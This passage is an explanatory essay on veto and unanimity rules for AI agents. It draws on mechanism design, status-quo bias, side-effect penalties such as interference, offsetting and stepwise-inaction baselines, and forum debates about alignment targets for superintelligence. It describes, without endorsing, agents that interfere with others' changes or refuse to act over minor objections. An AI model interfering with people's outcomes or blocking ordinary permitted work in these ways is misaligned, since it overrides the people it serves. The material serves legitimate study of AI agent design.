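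An AI agent should therefore watch both the number of affected people and the worst loss that any of them could plausibly claim. If the company fits a quieter motor, so that no household can lose more than 7, it can satisfy every household by paying each one 7, and it keeps 0.5 per household. This works for any number of households, and none of them has to report anything. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, find a similar exception for public projects, where large groups can go ahead if everyone knows that even the least enthusiastic members would accept an equal risk of being picked to pay.

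### What truthful payment schemes give up

Economists have designed payments that make people report honestly and lead to the right decision. Each design avoids the impossibility result by dropping one of that result's assumptions.

*Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments* give up budget balance. In the street example, each household would receive the highest loss it could have reported without stopping the route, so its own report can't raise its payment. Suppose all ten households lose 5 each. Nine of them report 45 in total, so the tenth could have reported up to 30 without pushing the sum over 75. No household can lose more than 10, so the tenth receives 10. Each of the others also receives 10, and the company owes 100 for a route that earns 75. Across all possible losses, the deficit averages about 25, and with a hundred households it averages about 250. Xi and Xie note that such payments always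 run a deficit in problems of this kind, and that the deficit can grow with the population even in the cheapest version.

A city that valued fast deliveries might cover the shortfall, but taxpayers would then be paying mainly to stop sound sleepers from claiming to be light sleepers. If a developer covered it instead to win public acceptance, its costs would rise with each additional street.

*Expected-externality payments*, which Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described in 1979, balance the budget but drop voluntary participation. They reward each household according to the effect its report is expected to have on everyone else, and the group shares the cost of the rewards. A household that exaggerates makes a worthwhile route less likely and loses part of its reward. But on a long street, one report has almost no effect, so all the rewards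 are nearly the same. The company can afford at most 7.5 for each household, so a household that loses 9 ends up 1.5 worse off. About a quarter of the households would be worse off and have no right to refuse.

Ledyard and Palfrey show that when people have only two possible valuations, a vote with a suitable threshold can also identify the worthwhile projects, but the people who are outvoted have no veto either.

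Asking earlier is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Goldluecke and Schmitz (2018) point out that the parties can reach the best outcome if the person harmed learns the size of the harm only after signing the contract. Before the first night run, nobody on the street has heard the robot, and each household expects to lose 5. All ten would then accept an offer of 6 each, leaving the company 15. Afterwards, some will discover that they lose 9 and will be unable to withdraw. This resembles Buchanan and Tullock's consent to rules and has the same weakness, because a shift worker who already knows that noise ruins her sleep won't accept 6.

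Neeman proposes letting the firm pollute up to some level without asking anybody, and requiring everyone's consent to go beyond it. A resident who refuses would no longer get clean air, so exaggerating the harm would bring less benefit. At the right level, the temptations to overstate and understate the harm roughly offset each other. Neeman shows that voluntary bargaining then works perfectly in some cases, and that a small amount of compulsion is enough in others. The level doesn't have to be exact, so lawmakers could set one for each broad class of dispute.

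How much this helps depends on how the harm and earnings are spread across runs. If a few runs a week earn most of the money and do little damage, starting with a right to make those runs is already close to the best outcome. In the street example, every run earns the same amount and does the same harm. Suppose the company may already run the route on half the nights. On a long street, it would have to pay each household 5 for the other half, enough to satisfy someone who loses 10 at full use, but those nights earn it only 3.75. Only a starting right to run every night leads to the best outcome there, and that right abolishes the veto.

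### When neighbours hear the same noise

Independence of people's losses is the least realistic of the four assumptions for a robot on a street. If the robot turns out to be loud, everybody's loss goes up. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that the impossibility result can fail when losses are correlated. In his model, each household has a veto and none has to pay, but an efficient decision is still affordable with enough people.

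His method relies on a disturbed household thinking it more likely that others are disturbed too. Suppose each of ten households loses either 10 or nothing, and the share of people whom this kind of noise disturbs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The route is worthwhile if at most seven households are disturbed. Keeping the undisturbed households honest adds only a tenth to the company's costs, whereas it would double them if there were no link between neighbours. The company pays the disturbed households only if all ten claim to be disturbed, which an undisturbed household considers unlikely.

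If all ten households report a disturbance, the route doesn't run and each receives 28. If between one and nine do, nobody receives anything, so a household that the route does disturb is never compensated. Each disturbed household still breaks even on average, given what it knows when it reports, which satisfies voluntary participation as Pesendorfer defines it. People who wanted a veto to protect their sleep would be unlikely to consider that voluntary. The ten households could also agree to all report a disturbance and collect 280 between them for a route that never ran.

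Pesendorfer's result also depends on people knowing something about the general level of harm that the company doesn't. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this is common, because figures about a whole group tend to be public. If the company publishes noise measurements and complaint rates from other streets, everyone has the same information about how much harm the robot does. The remaining differences, such as who sleeps lightly, may be close to independent, in which case the impossibility result applies again. The company should still publish the figures, because people can't judge an offer without them.

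### Honest mistakes add up

So far every household has known its own loss. People also make mistakes. They misread a notice, confuse one company's robot with another's, or expect a noise that never comes. Suppose an action harms nobody, and each person wrongly objects with a small probability e, independently of the others. Under a unanimity rule the chance that somebody blocks it is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

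If each person with a veto mistakenly objects to 1 per cent of harmless actions, independently of the others, a group of ten will block a harmless action 9.6 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred will block it 63 per cent of the time. To keep wrongful blocks below 5 per cent in a group of a hundred, each person could make a mistake only about once in 2,000 decisions. At the 1 per cent error rate, an agent doing a job that takes twenty harmless actions, each affecting ten people, will finish without a mistaken objection only 13 per cent of the time.

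The agent can easily reduce slips by asking every objector to confirm. If somebody who slipped once has a 1 per cent chance of slipping again, a hundred people would block a harmless action only about 1 per cent of the time. Asking again doesn't correct an objector who has been misinformed, because they will give the same wrong answer.

An agent that predicts objections instead of asking for them will also make mistakes. Suppose its estimate of each household's loss has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. If it stops whenever an estimate is above zero, it will flag half of the households that would lose nothing, and with ten such households it will almost never act. It therefore needs a higher cutoff. With a cutoff of 2.33, it wrongly flags an unharmed household 1 per cent of the time and wrongly stops 9.6 per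 cent of the time when there are ten of them.

On a street of a hundred households, the agent has to raise the cutoff to 3.09 to keep wrongful stops that rare, which weakens everyone's protection. It now misses 86 per cent of real losses of 2, compared with 63 per cent on the shorter street, though it still notices about 97 per cent of losses of 5. Prediction can therefore protect people in large groups from serious harm, but an agent that also tries to prevent every small harm will do very little.

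The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a single model's errors probably aren't. If the model overestimates the noise of a new type of wheel, it may flag everyone on the street at once. For the same individual error rate, shared errors make wrongful stops less frequent than the formula predicts. But if the model underestimates the noise, it will overlook all the light sleepers at once.

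### Complaints as training data

Complaints are an obvious source for a learned estimate of harm. Once people know that the agent learns from complaints, they have a reason to exaggerate, just as they do when reports set the payment, except that they gain a quieter street instead of money. A household that objects to every delivery, including those it doesn't mind, teaches the agent to stay away.

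An aggregate penalty doesn't avoid this. Suppose the agent adds up reported losses and runs the route if the total is below 75. If all ten households lose 5, the true total is 50. Six of them can stop the route by reporting 10 each, which brings the total to 80. No household can do so alone, whereas under a veto one false objection is enough.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this concern to a common way of training language models. People called labellers compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The paper defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misrepresenting their preferences, whatever data the others supply. A looser version allows a gain of at most ε, a small amount the designer chooses. The paper judges a trained model by comparing the average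 welfare it produces with the best any model could achieve.

This is the same truthfulness condition as in the street example, applied to a model's behaviour instead of a route. But even if the method is perfectly strategyproof, average welfare has the same drawback as an aggregate penalty. The paper also assumes that the labellers represent the population whose preferences the model should serve. Neighbours who complain to a delivery company probably don't represent their street, since people who sleep soundly have little reason to write.

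## How a veto favours the existing state of affairs

Even if everyone reports their harm honestly, a veto protects each person only from changes. It can't stop a harm that is already happening, because that harm can continue without a vote. *Status-quo bias* here means the advantage a decision rule gives to leaving things as they are.

Suppose one of the ten households keeps a refrigerated van outside its door. The compressor runs all night, which is a loss of 5 for each of the nine neighbours, or 45 in total. The agent that schedules parking could send the van to a space around the corner, but the owner would have to walk further, a loss of 4. An agent that subtracts losses from gains would score the move at 41 and go ahead. Under the veto rule, the owner refuses and the van stays. The nine neighbours also have vetoes, but they can't use them to move the van because a veto only blocks a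 proposed change.

Now suppose the van has always stood around the corner, and its owner asks for the space outside the door. Any neighbour can refuse, so the van stays where it is. The people and their losses are the same in both cases, and only the van's starting place differs.

The neighbours can pay the owner to move the van. If each offers 0.5, the owner receives 4.5 for a loss of 4, and all ten households end up better off. But the neighbours would be paying the person who disturbs them, and the owner could hold out for nearly 45. If the owner had needed their consent to park there, the neighbours would have had a quiet street without paying. People who expect such payments also have a reason to start a nuisance before the agent arrives.

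### Rae and Tullock on harm without a decision

Rae's case against unanimity in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) centres on private harm done while government policy stays the same. If the law permits a factory's smoke, leaving the law alone is also a policy, and the neighbours may never have agreed to it. Rae quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". The law must either allow the smoke or restrict it, so somebody may have to live under a rule they reject. Rae concludes that a universal right of consent is logically impossible.

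This problem gets worse as more people are affected, as does the problem of mistaken objections. If each of a thousand people has an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmed, the chance that nobody is harmed is about 1 in 23,000. So in a whole town, an agent is about as unlikely to have everyone's consent to do nothing as to act.

The default differs between versions of the rule. Rae points out that Wicksell required unanimity to continue spending as well as to increase it, so a single member could end an existing programme. Rae reads John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina politician who defended slavery, as wanting minorities to be able to block new policies and also escape existing ones. Somebody who moves to the example street after the night route has begun could stop the route if the agent needs renewed consent to continue it, but would have to put up with it if the agent needs consent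 only for changes. Neither version helps the neighbours deal with the van, which doesn't belong to the agent.

A veto also gives people no power to make proposals. Rae observes that an elite can skew decisions without any sinister motive, by searching for alternatives that suit itself. The delivery company's agent would look for profitable routes, and the households could reject each one without ever getting the agent to suggest moving the van.

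In Rae's harshest example, unanimity would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while somebody else's sick child went unfed. Wicksell demanded a fair starting distribution to prevent such cases, but a rule that requires only consent omits that condition.

Tullock (1975), in *Comment on Rae's “The Limits of Consensual Decision”*, took a more favourable view of private dealings. He held that markets make every Pareto improvement where there are no externalities, and nearly every one where externalities are trivial, as he thought they usually are. On redistribution, he cited work by Harold Hochman and James Rodgers on transfers that benefit the giver as well as the receiver, for instance because the giver cares about poverty. He added that most redistribution in modern welfare states takes place within the middle class, with only modest sums going from rich to poor. That gives some reason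 to doubt that abandoning unanimity would help the sick child much.

Tullock's points work best for ordinary trades that affect only the buyer and the seller. They are less helpful for an agent working among strangers, where the problem is the externalities, and redistribution that needs the giver's consent still leaves the decision with whoever already owns the goods. But Rae concedes that other rules share many of unanimity's faults. They too let some people impose changes on others and can miss changes that would benefit everyone. He shows that unanimity doesn't free people from one another's power, but not that majority rule treats them better.

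### Samuels and Buchanan on cedars and apple trees

Petach's *Whose State and Whose Economy* recounts how economists had argued over a similar problem a few years earlier, using a case about tree disease. Cedar rust is a fungus that lives harmlessly on red cedars and then attacks the leaves and fruit of apple trees. A Virginia law of 1914 allowed the state entomologist to destroy certain cedars within two miles of an orchard without compensating their owners. The owners sued, and in 1928 the US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Miller v. Schoene*. It reasoned that doing nothing and letting the disease damage the orchards would also have been a choice by the state.

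In 1971 the economist Warren Samuels used the case to argue that unanimity can't guide a government when people have conflicting interests. The cedar owners would object to felling the trees, and the orchard owners would object to leaving them alone. Buchanan replied in 1972 that the two groups might have settled the matter by bargaining. If there were too many people for that to be practical, he argued, an efficient public decision would still have needed everyone's consent, and the uncompensated cedar owners had not given theirs. He accepted that both groups might earlier have agreed to let a majority decide such questions. If they had, he thought, the court should have checked only whether the legislature had followed the constitution, without judging what the trees were worth.

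Buchanan and Samuels continued the argument by letter and published the exchange as *On Some Fundamental Issues in Political Economy* (1975). Samuels wrote that the unanimity rule entrenches people who are already privileged "by giving them a veto". He also pointed out that markets constantly make some people worse off without their consent. Under unanimity, attempts to correct these changes would need everyone's consent. A new shop can ruin an old one, for example, but the old shopkeeper would need the new one's agreement to get help from the government.

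In his defence, Buchanan argued that people need to know their rights before they can trade. If the state may redefine those rights at any time, nobody has a reason to organise an exchange, and arguments over how to divide wealth can prevent people from creating more of it. He rejected the political position that Samuels attributed to him. Some economists on the other side of politics from Samuels shared his suspicion. Petach quotes the libertarian Murray Rothbard, who called the unanimity rule a fallacious support for the status quo, "whatever the status quo happens to be".

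Buchanan's argument supports having a settled baseline, but not necessarily the present one. Petach, drawing on Samuels, notes that if free bargaining reaches an efficient result from any initial assignment of rights, society loses nothing by assigning them as equally as possible. Before any delivery agents arrive, a city could announce that every household has a right to quiet after ten at night. Companies would then know whose consent to buy, and the baseline would be as settled as if the law permitted noise.

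### Thirteen states and one import duty

The United States worked under a unanimity rule of this kind in the 1780s. Congress could not tax and depended on money from the states. In February 1781 it asked them for permission to collect a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. The request did not originally need every state's approval. Congress had even provided for the duty to begin without any state whose legislature the war prevented from meeting, as *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024) explains. Less than a month after the request, the Articles of Confederation took effect, and it became a constitutional amendment that all thirteen states had to approve.

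By the autumn of 1782 only Rhode Island had not approved the duty. According to the history chapter *Poverty and Peril*, Rhode Island complained that the duty would fall hardest on trading states and saw it as a threat to its liberties. In December Virginia withdrew its approval, which ended the attempt.

Congress tried again in April 1783, by a vote of nine states to one, with Rhode Island against. Under the terms in CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), the duty would last at most 25 years and pay only war debts, and the states would appoint its collectors. Nothing would take effect until every state had agreed. By the summer of 1786 all except New York had consented, according to a history excerpted on the reading site Bookmate.

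That count overstates how complete the agreement was. A New York writer calling himself "A Republican" claimed in 1787 that no state had fully adopted the plan. CSAC's *The Incorporation of State-Guaranteed Rights unto the Confederation Government, 1783–1786* (2024) reprints his essay alongside the Massachusetts act, which agreed to the duty only if collectors respected jury trial and did not break into homes at night. The writer wanted Congress to have money but not power, because power "might destroy our liberties". Some of the resistance therefore came from a real fear of central government, not just a wish for better terms.

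The people waiting for Congress to repay them could not veto its lack of income. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 22* (1787) that people feel safe when an action needs wide agreement and forget the harm that comes from "keeping affairs in the same unfavorable posture". He was not neutral, since he was campaigning for a new constitution and had served on the committee that prepared the 1783 proposal.

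The reformers never won unanimous consent to the 1783 duty, and they got their tax by replacing the unanimity rule. The new Constitution gave Congress the power to tax and needed only nine states to take effect. Johnson, in *Impost Begat Convention*, finds that the quarrel over the duty also set the terms of New York's debate on whether to ratify the Constitution.

### Three baselines for an AI agent

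A developer has to decide what counts as the existing state for an agent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines:

- Starting state: how things stood when somebody first switched the agent on.
- Inaction: how things would stand now if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction: how things would stand if the agent did nothing now instead of taking its next action.

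Suppose a household's situation was worth 10 when the company launched its agent. Since then the city has begun roadworks, which reduce that value by 6, and the agent has installed a parcel locker under the household's window, which reduces it by another 3. The situation is now worth 1. The table compares four possible next steps with each baseline. A minus sign means the household could veto the step.

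| Next step | Worth afterwards | Starting state (10) | Agent never acted (4) | Agent pauses now (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | −9 | −3 | 0 |
| Fit a smaller locker | 3 | −7 | −1 | +2 |
| Remove the locker | 4 | −6 | 0 | +3 |
| Remove it and put up a noise screen | 7 | −3 | +3 | +6 |

The smaller locker counts as a harm under two of the baselines and a benefit under the third. If the developer uses the starting state as the baseline, the veto rule forbids every option in the table, including doing nothing. The agent could comply only by removing its locker and ending the roadworks, even if the city is replacing a water main that everyone needs. An agent that is penalised for every departure from the starting state has a similar reason to interfere with changes that others make. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls this the interference problem.

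Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), tested for interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a person who would eat it. The agent had a different task, but it also earned a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and eating the sushi would rule out any future task that needed it. The agent interfered with the person's meal when it had no baseline, but left the dish alone when the researchers added a baseline of doing nothing.

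They define the incentive precisely. Take away the reward for the agent's own task, so that only the side-effect reward remains. Let W(π) be the total side-effect reward that the agent can expect from behaviour π, and let π₀ be the baseline behaviour. The agent has an incentive to interfere if

W(π) > W(π₀) for some behaviour π

This means that an agent with no job to do would still gain by doing something. The remedy is to cap the reward for each future task i. In an environment without chance events, the agent receives credit in proportion to

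min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

where s is the actual state, s′ is the state that the baseline behaviour would have produced, and Vᵢ measures how achievable the task is from each. The loss-only criterion in the doll experiment had the same form but used the starting state in place of s′. In the restaurant, the person would have eaten the sushi by default, so saving it earns the agent nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the cap removes the incentive to interfere when nothing happens by chance.

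They also reason that bad outcomes of the default don't count as the agent's side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. An agent designed this way would leave the sushi alone, but its side-effect reward would also give it no reason to move the refrigerated van.

Measuring an agent's impact against a world in which it never acted causes a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose an agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt. But some undoing is welcome, such as removing a locker that bothers people. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests using the task's reward to specify which changes should stay. The agent in the example would then keep earning reward for as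 long as the vase was safe.

Stepwise inaction prevents both kinds of undoing. Krakovna and colleagues show how this can be a drawback, using the example of an agent that leaves a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The method penalises the agent for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. If the method measured from the start, when the vase was safe, the agent would have a reason to close the door.

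Stepwise inaction is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) subtracts the value of doing nothing from the value of taking an action in the same state, and treats the difference as the action's effect on the environment. The agent is therefore never penalised for doing nothing, nor penalised repeatedly for one act.

If a company asked people to approve a change today, they would probably compare it with the current situation. The company could therefore install a large locker without asking and later win consent for a slightly smaller one. Comparing the agent's work with a world in which it never acted would prevent this, since the smaller locker fails that test and full removal passes it. But somebody then has to work out what would have happened without the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) did this in a simulation by running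 the world forward many times without the agent's actions, because small chance events could lead to very different results, but events on a real street can't be rerun this way.

### Habit and uncertainty

People may also prefer an existing arrangement whatever the voting rule. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. People chose an option more often when it was described as the existing arrangement than when it appeared in a neutral list. No one else could veto their choice, so the bias came from the choosers themselves.

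Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik described another cause in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). In their model, voters are rational, but some don't know whether they will gain. Suppose a new parking timetable would leave six of ten households better off by 5 each and the other four worse off by 5 each. Four households know they will gain. The remaining six know only that two of them will gain and four will lose, so each expects to lose about 1.7 on average. All six vote against the timetable, and it fails even though it would have benefited a majority. If the timetable were already in force, the six households that gained would vote to keep it.

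Uncertainty had the opposite effect on the night route. All ten households faced the same odds, so an early offer could win everyone's consent. The parking timetable fails because the odds are unequal and nobody offers compensation.

These causes need different remedies. A neutral description of the choices may weaken people's attachment to the familiar one, and a trial month would show the six uncertain households how the change affects them. Neither remedy would get the van moved under a veto, because its owner knows exactly what they would lose. But a veto can give habit and uncertainty more influence, since one person who is attached to the current arrangement or worried about changing it can block everyone else.

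### When doing nothing is the better default

A bias towards inaction is useful when a mistake would be permanent and people can learn more by waiting. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing 60. Acting now gains 9 − 6 = 3 on average. If a month of testing would show which outcome to expect, people could wait and act only if the result was favourable. Waiting then gains 9 − c on average, where c is the loss from keeping the present situation for that month, so waiting is better whenever c is below 6.

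If the agent could undo a mistake after a loss of only 5, acting now would be worth 8.5, and waiting would make sense only if c were below 0.5. If people learned nothing during a month's delay, they would lose c and face the same gamble afterwards. This defence of the veto therefore applies to permanent harms that people are still learning about, and it weakens as the present harm grows.

Doing nothing can be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) warns that inaction baselines don't always represent safe behaviour. For example, an agent driving a car at speed can't safely stop steering while it waits for consent. Krakovna and colleagues add that it may not be obvious what doing nothing means for an agent whose environment has no such action.

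The van's owner can't use this defence, because the compressor costs the neighbours 45 every night and the agent could put the van back the next morning if the move turned out badly. The cedar owners had a stronger case for using it, since a felled tree takes decades to replace, but an orchard owner whose trees were dying could have made much the same argument.

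## Whose objections count, and whether any action survives them

Suppose one man on the example street sleeps through any noise but objects to the night route because the family next door would get its parcels sooner, and he thinks they deserve no comforts. The route makes him worse off by his own standards, so a rule that counts every kind of loss lets him block it. A delivery company can probably pay him or choose another street. The problem is harder for an AI whose actions would affect everyone alive, because a few people in any large population want others to suffer.

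The most detailed argument about this concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It took place mostly in forum posts and comments and relies on thought experiments.

### A parliament for everyone alive

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should do. Roughly, the AI would do what most people would agree they wanted if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves better.

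People might still disagree after all that reflection, and one version of the proposal handles this with an imaginary parliament. Bostrom (2009) suggested such a parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In the version for a superintelligence, the delegates represent people instead of theories. They bargain as if such a lottery would settle the vote, although no lottery takes place.

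The imagined lottery protects minorities, because a majority that ignores them runs some risk of losing everything. In Arbital's example, even a small group of people who care deeply about animals could prevent cruelty, since few others would gain much from it.

Thomas Cederborg noticed that the lottery also rewards people who want to hurt others, because the other delegates will concede more to someone who wants to inflict more harm. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), he imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. The other delegates must treat that punishment as a real possibility, so they will accept a terrible compromise to get the fanatics to vote for something milder.

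Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, and his example shows how the numbers work. Suppose a share f of the population wants Hell for everybody else, and all the others want Heaven. An ordinary person values Heaven at 1, getting nothing at 0 and Hell at −H. If the talks fail, that person's delegate expects

(1 − f) × 1 − f × H

With f = 1 per cent and H = 100, this comes to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The other 99 per cent would do better to give the fanatics the entire future in exchange for being left alone.

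The result depends on suffering being much worse than happiness is good. One critic replied that a superintelligence could design minds whose best experiences were about as good as their worst were bad. If the two were equal (H = 1), fanatics would need to make up half the population to have the same power. The critic also thought that true fanatics were rare, but at H = 100, even one fanatic per thousand people could make everyone else lose a tenth of the value of Heaven.

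Removing the lottery creates a different danger. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) points out that even a narrow majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, if its members agreed about everything. The same post explains that the parliament looked safe in its original use because a person's moral theories seldom require the AI to hurt the other theories. Among billions of people, however, some are bound to want others hurt.

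### Only Pareto improvements

In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, makes a proposal that resembles a veto. He argues that people who plan to use very powerful AI should propose something as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. He suggests collecting everyone's specifications and looking for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback. His fallback is the random dictator policy, in which a randomly chosen person decides.

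In April 2024 Cederborg objected that this would give fanatics the same power they have in the parliament. Davidad replied that the person drawn could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. This rules out hell, because its victims would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

This removes the threat in Yudkowsky's example. If a fanatic wins the draw, nobody else can fall below 0, so an ordinary person can expect at least 0.99. But that figure assumes the other 99 per cent can choose Heaven. The fanatics would consider Heaven for heretics worse than a world without superintelligence, so if their preferences count like anyone else's, Heaven is not a Pareto improvement either.

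Cederborg argued that if any one person could block an action, no action would be left. He imagined two men, Gregg and Jeff, who are both committed to punishing heretics but have different religions. Between them they regard every living person as a heretic. Any action that helps someone makes Gregg or Jeff worse off, and any action that hurts someone makes that person worse off. The two men could therefore block every improvement for billions of people, including one that relieves a stranger's pain and affects nobody else.

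### Paying fanatics in cake

One reply to Cederborg uses an example with nine heretics and one fanatic, who have one cake each, and a machine that can bake 20 more. The heretics care about their own cake and about not being tortured. The fanatic also likes cake, but each cake that goes to a heretic bothers him as much as a cake of his own pleases him. If the machine gives him 11 cakes and each heretic one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and every heretic gains 1. The division is unfair, but it makes all ten better off. According to the reply, such improvements exist as long as the possible gains outweigh people's wish to make each other worse off, and fanatics and heretics already trade with one another.

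The example has only one fanatic, and a second one changes the result. Let k be how much Gregg and Jeff each mind the other's cake, compared with how much they enjoy their own. If Gregg gets x cakes and Jeff gets y, both are at least as well off as before only if

x ≥ k × y and y ≥ k × x

Putting the second condition into the first gives x ≥ k² × x. If k is above 1, no number of cakes can satisfy both men, because each cake that placates one of them upsets the other more.

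They can also block a gift to a third person. Suppose Gregg resents this person's cake as much as he resents Jeff's, while Jeff resents only Gregg's. Solving the two conditions shows that one cake for the third person requires k/(1 − k) further cakes to placate both men:

| How much each man minds a heretic's cake (k) | Extra cakes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 1 or more | no number is enough |

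The two don't have to be infinitely stubborn. It is enough that each would rather deny the other a cake than have one himself, and that between them they feel this way about everyone. That is still very unusual. The cake example's author later cited a survey in which over 20 per cent of people agreed that they would take a punch to make sure someone they disliked received two. Taken literally, that means a k of at least 0.5, but only towards a person they already disliked, and they only had to agree with the statement, not take the punch.

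Cederborg answered that some people would not drop their objections for any compensation. In his example, Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish a heretic named Dave. Bob would consider an AI that spared Dave unethical, and he would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the world's future, whatever he was offered in return. Dave refuses to be punished. A single fanatic is therefore enough to ensure that someone objects to anything the AI might do.

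Cederborg argued that Bob's morality combines three common attitudes: that some failures of duty make a person bad whatever else they do, that wrongdoers should be punished, and that it matters who is in charge. But people who hold all three may still give way when the alternative is disaster for themselves and their families. Cederborg accepted that many would, and replied that one exception among billions is enough for a veto.

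Whether an action can survive a veto therefore depends on how many people it affects. If one person in a million has an objection that no payment can overcome, the chance that ten households include such a person is about 0.001 per cent. In a city of 100,000 people it is nearly 10 per cent, and the world's population would include about 8,000 such people. Cederborg's argument is therefore a serious problem for a veto over a superintelligence but hardly matters for a delivery robot if the company can pay objectors. If it can't, even mild disapproval is enough to stop the route.

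### Ways out of the empty set

The person who gave the cake example at first put the chance that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements at 20 per cent. They suggested that Bob might change his mind once he knew more, or that the AI might build a successor that could not punish anyone and so had no duty to. Cederborg replied that Bob would see building such a successor as another way of letting Dave escape punishment. He also warned against designing the reflection process so that it made Bob more agreeable.

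The other writer eventually agreed that the objection was correct if the comparison is with a world without superintelligence. Bob dislikes the AI's existence, so he is worse off even if it does nothing. The writer then proposed comparing each action with what would happen if the same AI existed but did nothing. Bob could no longer object that the AI had been built, and doing nothing would always be allowed.

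Cederborg answered with a second Bob, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. This Bob thinks the world goes wrong only when the AI acts, so he objects to every action under the new baseline too. The other writer found him less convincing than the first Bob. But the second Bob's view is coherent, and his objections would have to count under a strict veto.

Another possible solution is Davidad's original wording, which asked for a result "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement. An AI could meet that standard even if no perfect improvement existed. But somebody would then have to decide whose losses to overlook, and Cederborg expected the result to favour fanatics who are barely willing to accept a bribe. In return, they would demand changes to how other people live, more than resources.

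If no action survives the vetoes, the AI at least does nothing terrible, which is an advantage over Hell. That advantage may not last, because whoever built an AI that refuses to act would probably build another with a looser rule.

### Leaving out objections about other people

Another approach is to count only losses to a person's own life. The fanatic's resentment then no longer counts, so the machine can give each of the ten people two cakes. On the example street, the man who begrudges his neighbours their parcels loses his veto, but a light sleeper keeps hers.

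The line becomes unclear if the man, like her, loses sleep, but because he is furious about the parcels. Counting his lost sleep lets moral disapproval back in, and ignoring it requires somebody to judge which causes of sleeplessness are legitimate.

Counting only losses to a person's own life also excludes objections that most people would want an agent to respect. A woman could not object on behalf of her father, who has dementia and can't read the notice. Nor could anyone stop an agent from demolishing an empty temple. Cederborg used temples to show that conflicts don't require hatred. Two worshippers want the AI to rebuild different temples from the same stones, and each would consider it unethical for the AI to choose the other temple. Together, their objections can leave the AI without a permitted action. The limit excludes both objections, so the AI can act, but the stones are left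 unprotected.

Cederborg's own rule is more selective. Under the change he proposes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI considers a preference about a person only if the preference shows concern for that person's wellbeing or the person would approve of the AI considering it. The daughter's objection counts because she is concerned for her father. Gregg's wish to see Jeff suffer doesn't count unless Jeff would approve of the AI considering it. In effect, each person can veto other people's hostile wishes about them, but not the AI's actions.

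Cederborg illustrates the difference in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* with a man who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else on Earth would prefer him to be someone who doesn't, and the AI could alter him without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change him, but one that gives each person a real say over preferences about them would leave him alone. Cederborg considers this influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

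The rule has gaps. A persecutor may sincerely believe that pain in this life will save a heretic from eternal pain in the next. His wish to inflict that pain could count as concern for the heretic's wellbeing, unless the designers define wellbeing. It is also unclear whom a preference is about. Bob could say that his objection is about the AI's conduct, not Dave, which would make Dave's approval irrelevant and still let Bob block everything. In the more ordinary case of the refrigerated van, the neighbours' wish to have it moved is about their own sleep, but the owner could call that wish a hostile preference about where he parks.

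### Sen's two readers

A designer could instead give each person a sphere, a set of matters that they alone decide. For example, others could not object to what someone reads or believes, and an agent could not interfere with it. *A list of core AI safety problems* includes a similar requirement that an AI's plans respect people's "natural boundaries".

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even small spheres can conflict with the Pareto principle, which here means that society should not choose an outcome if everyone prefers a particular alternative. His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first man is a prude who would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the second man read it. The second man would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from knowing that the prude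 had to.

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Second man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| The second man reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

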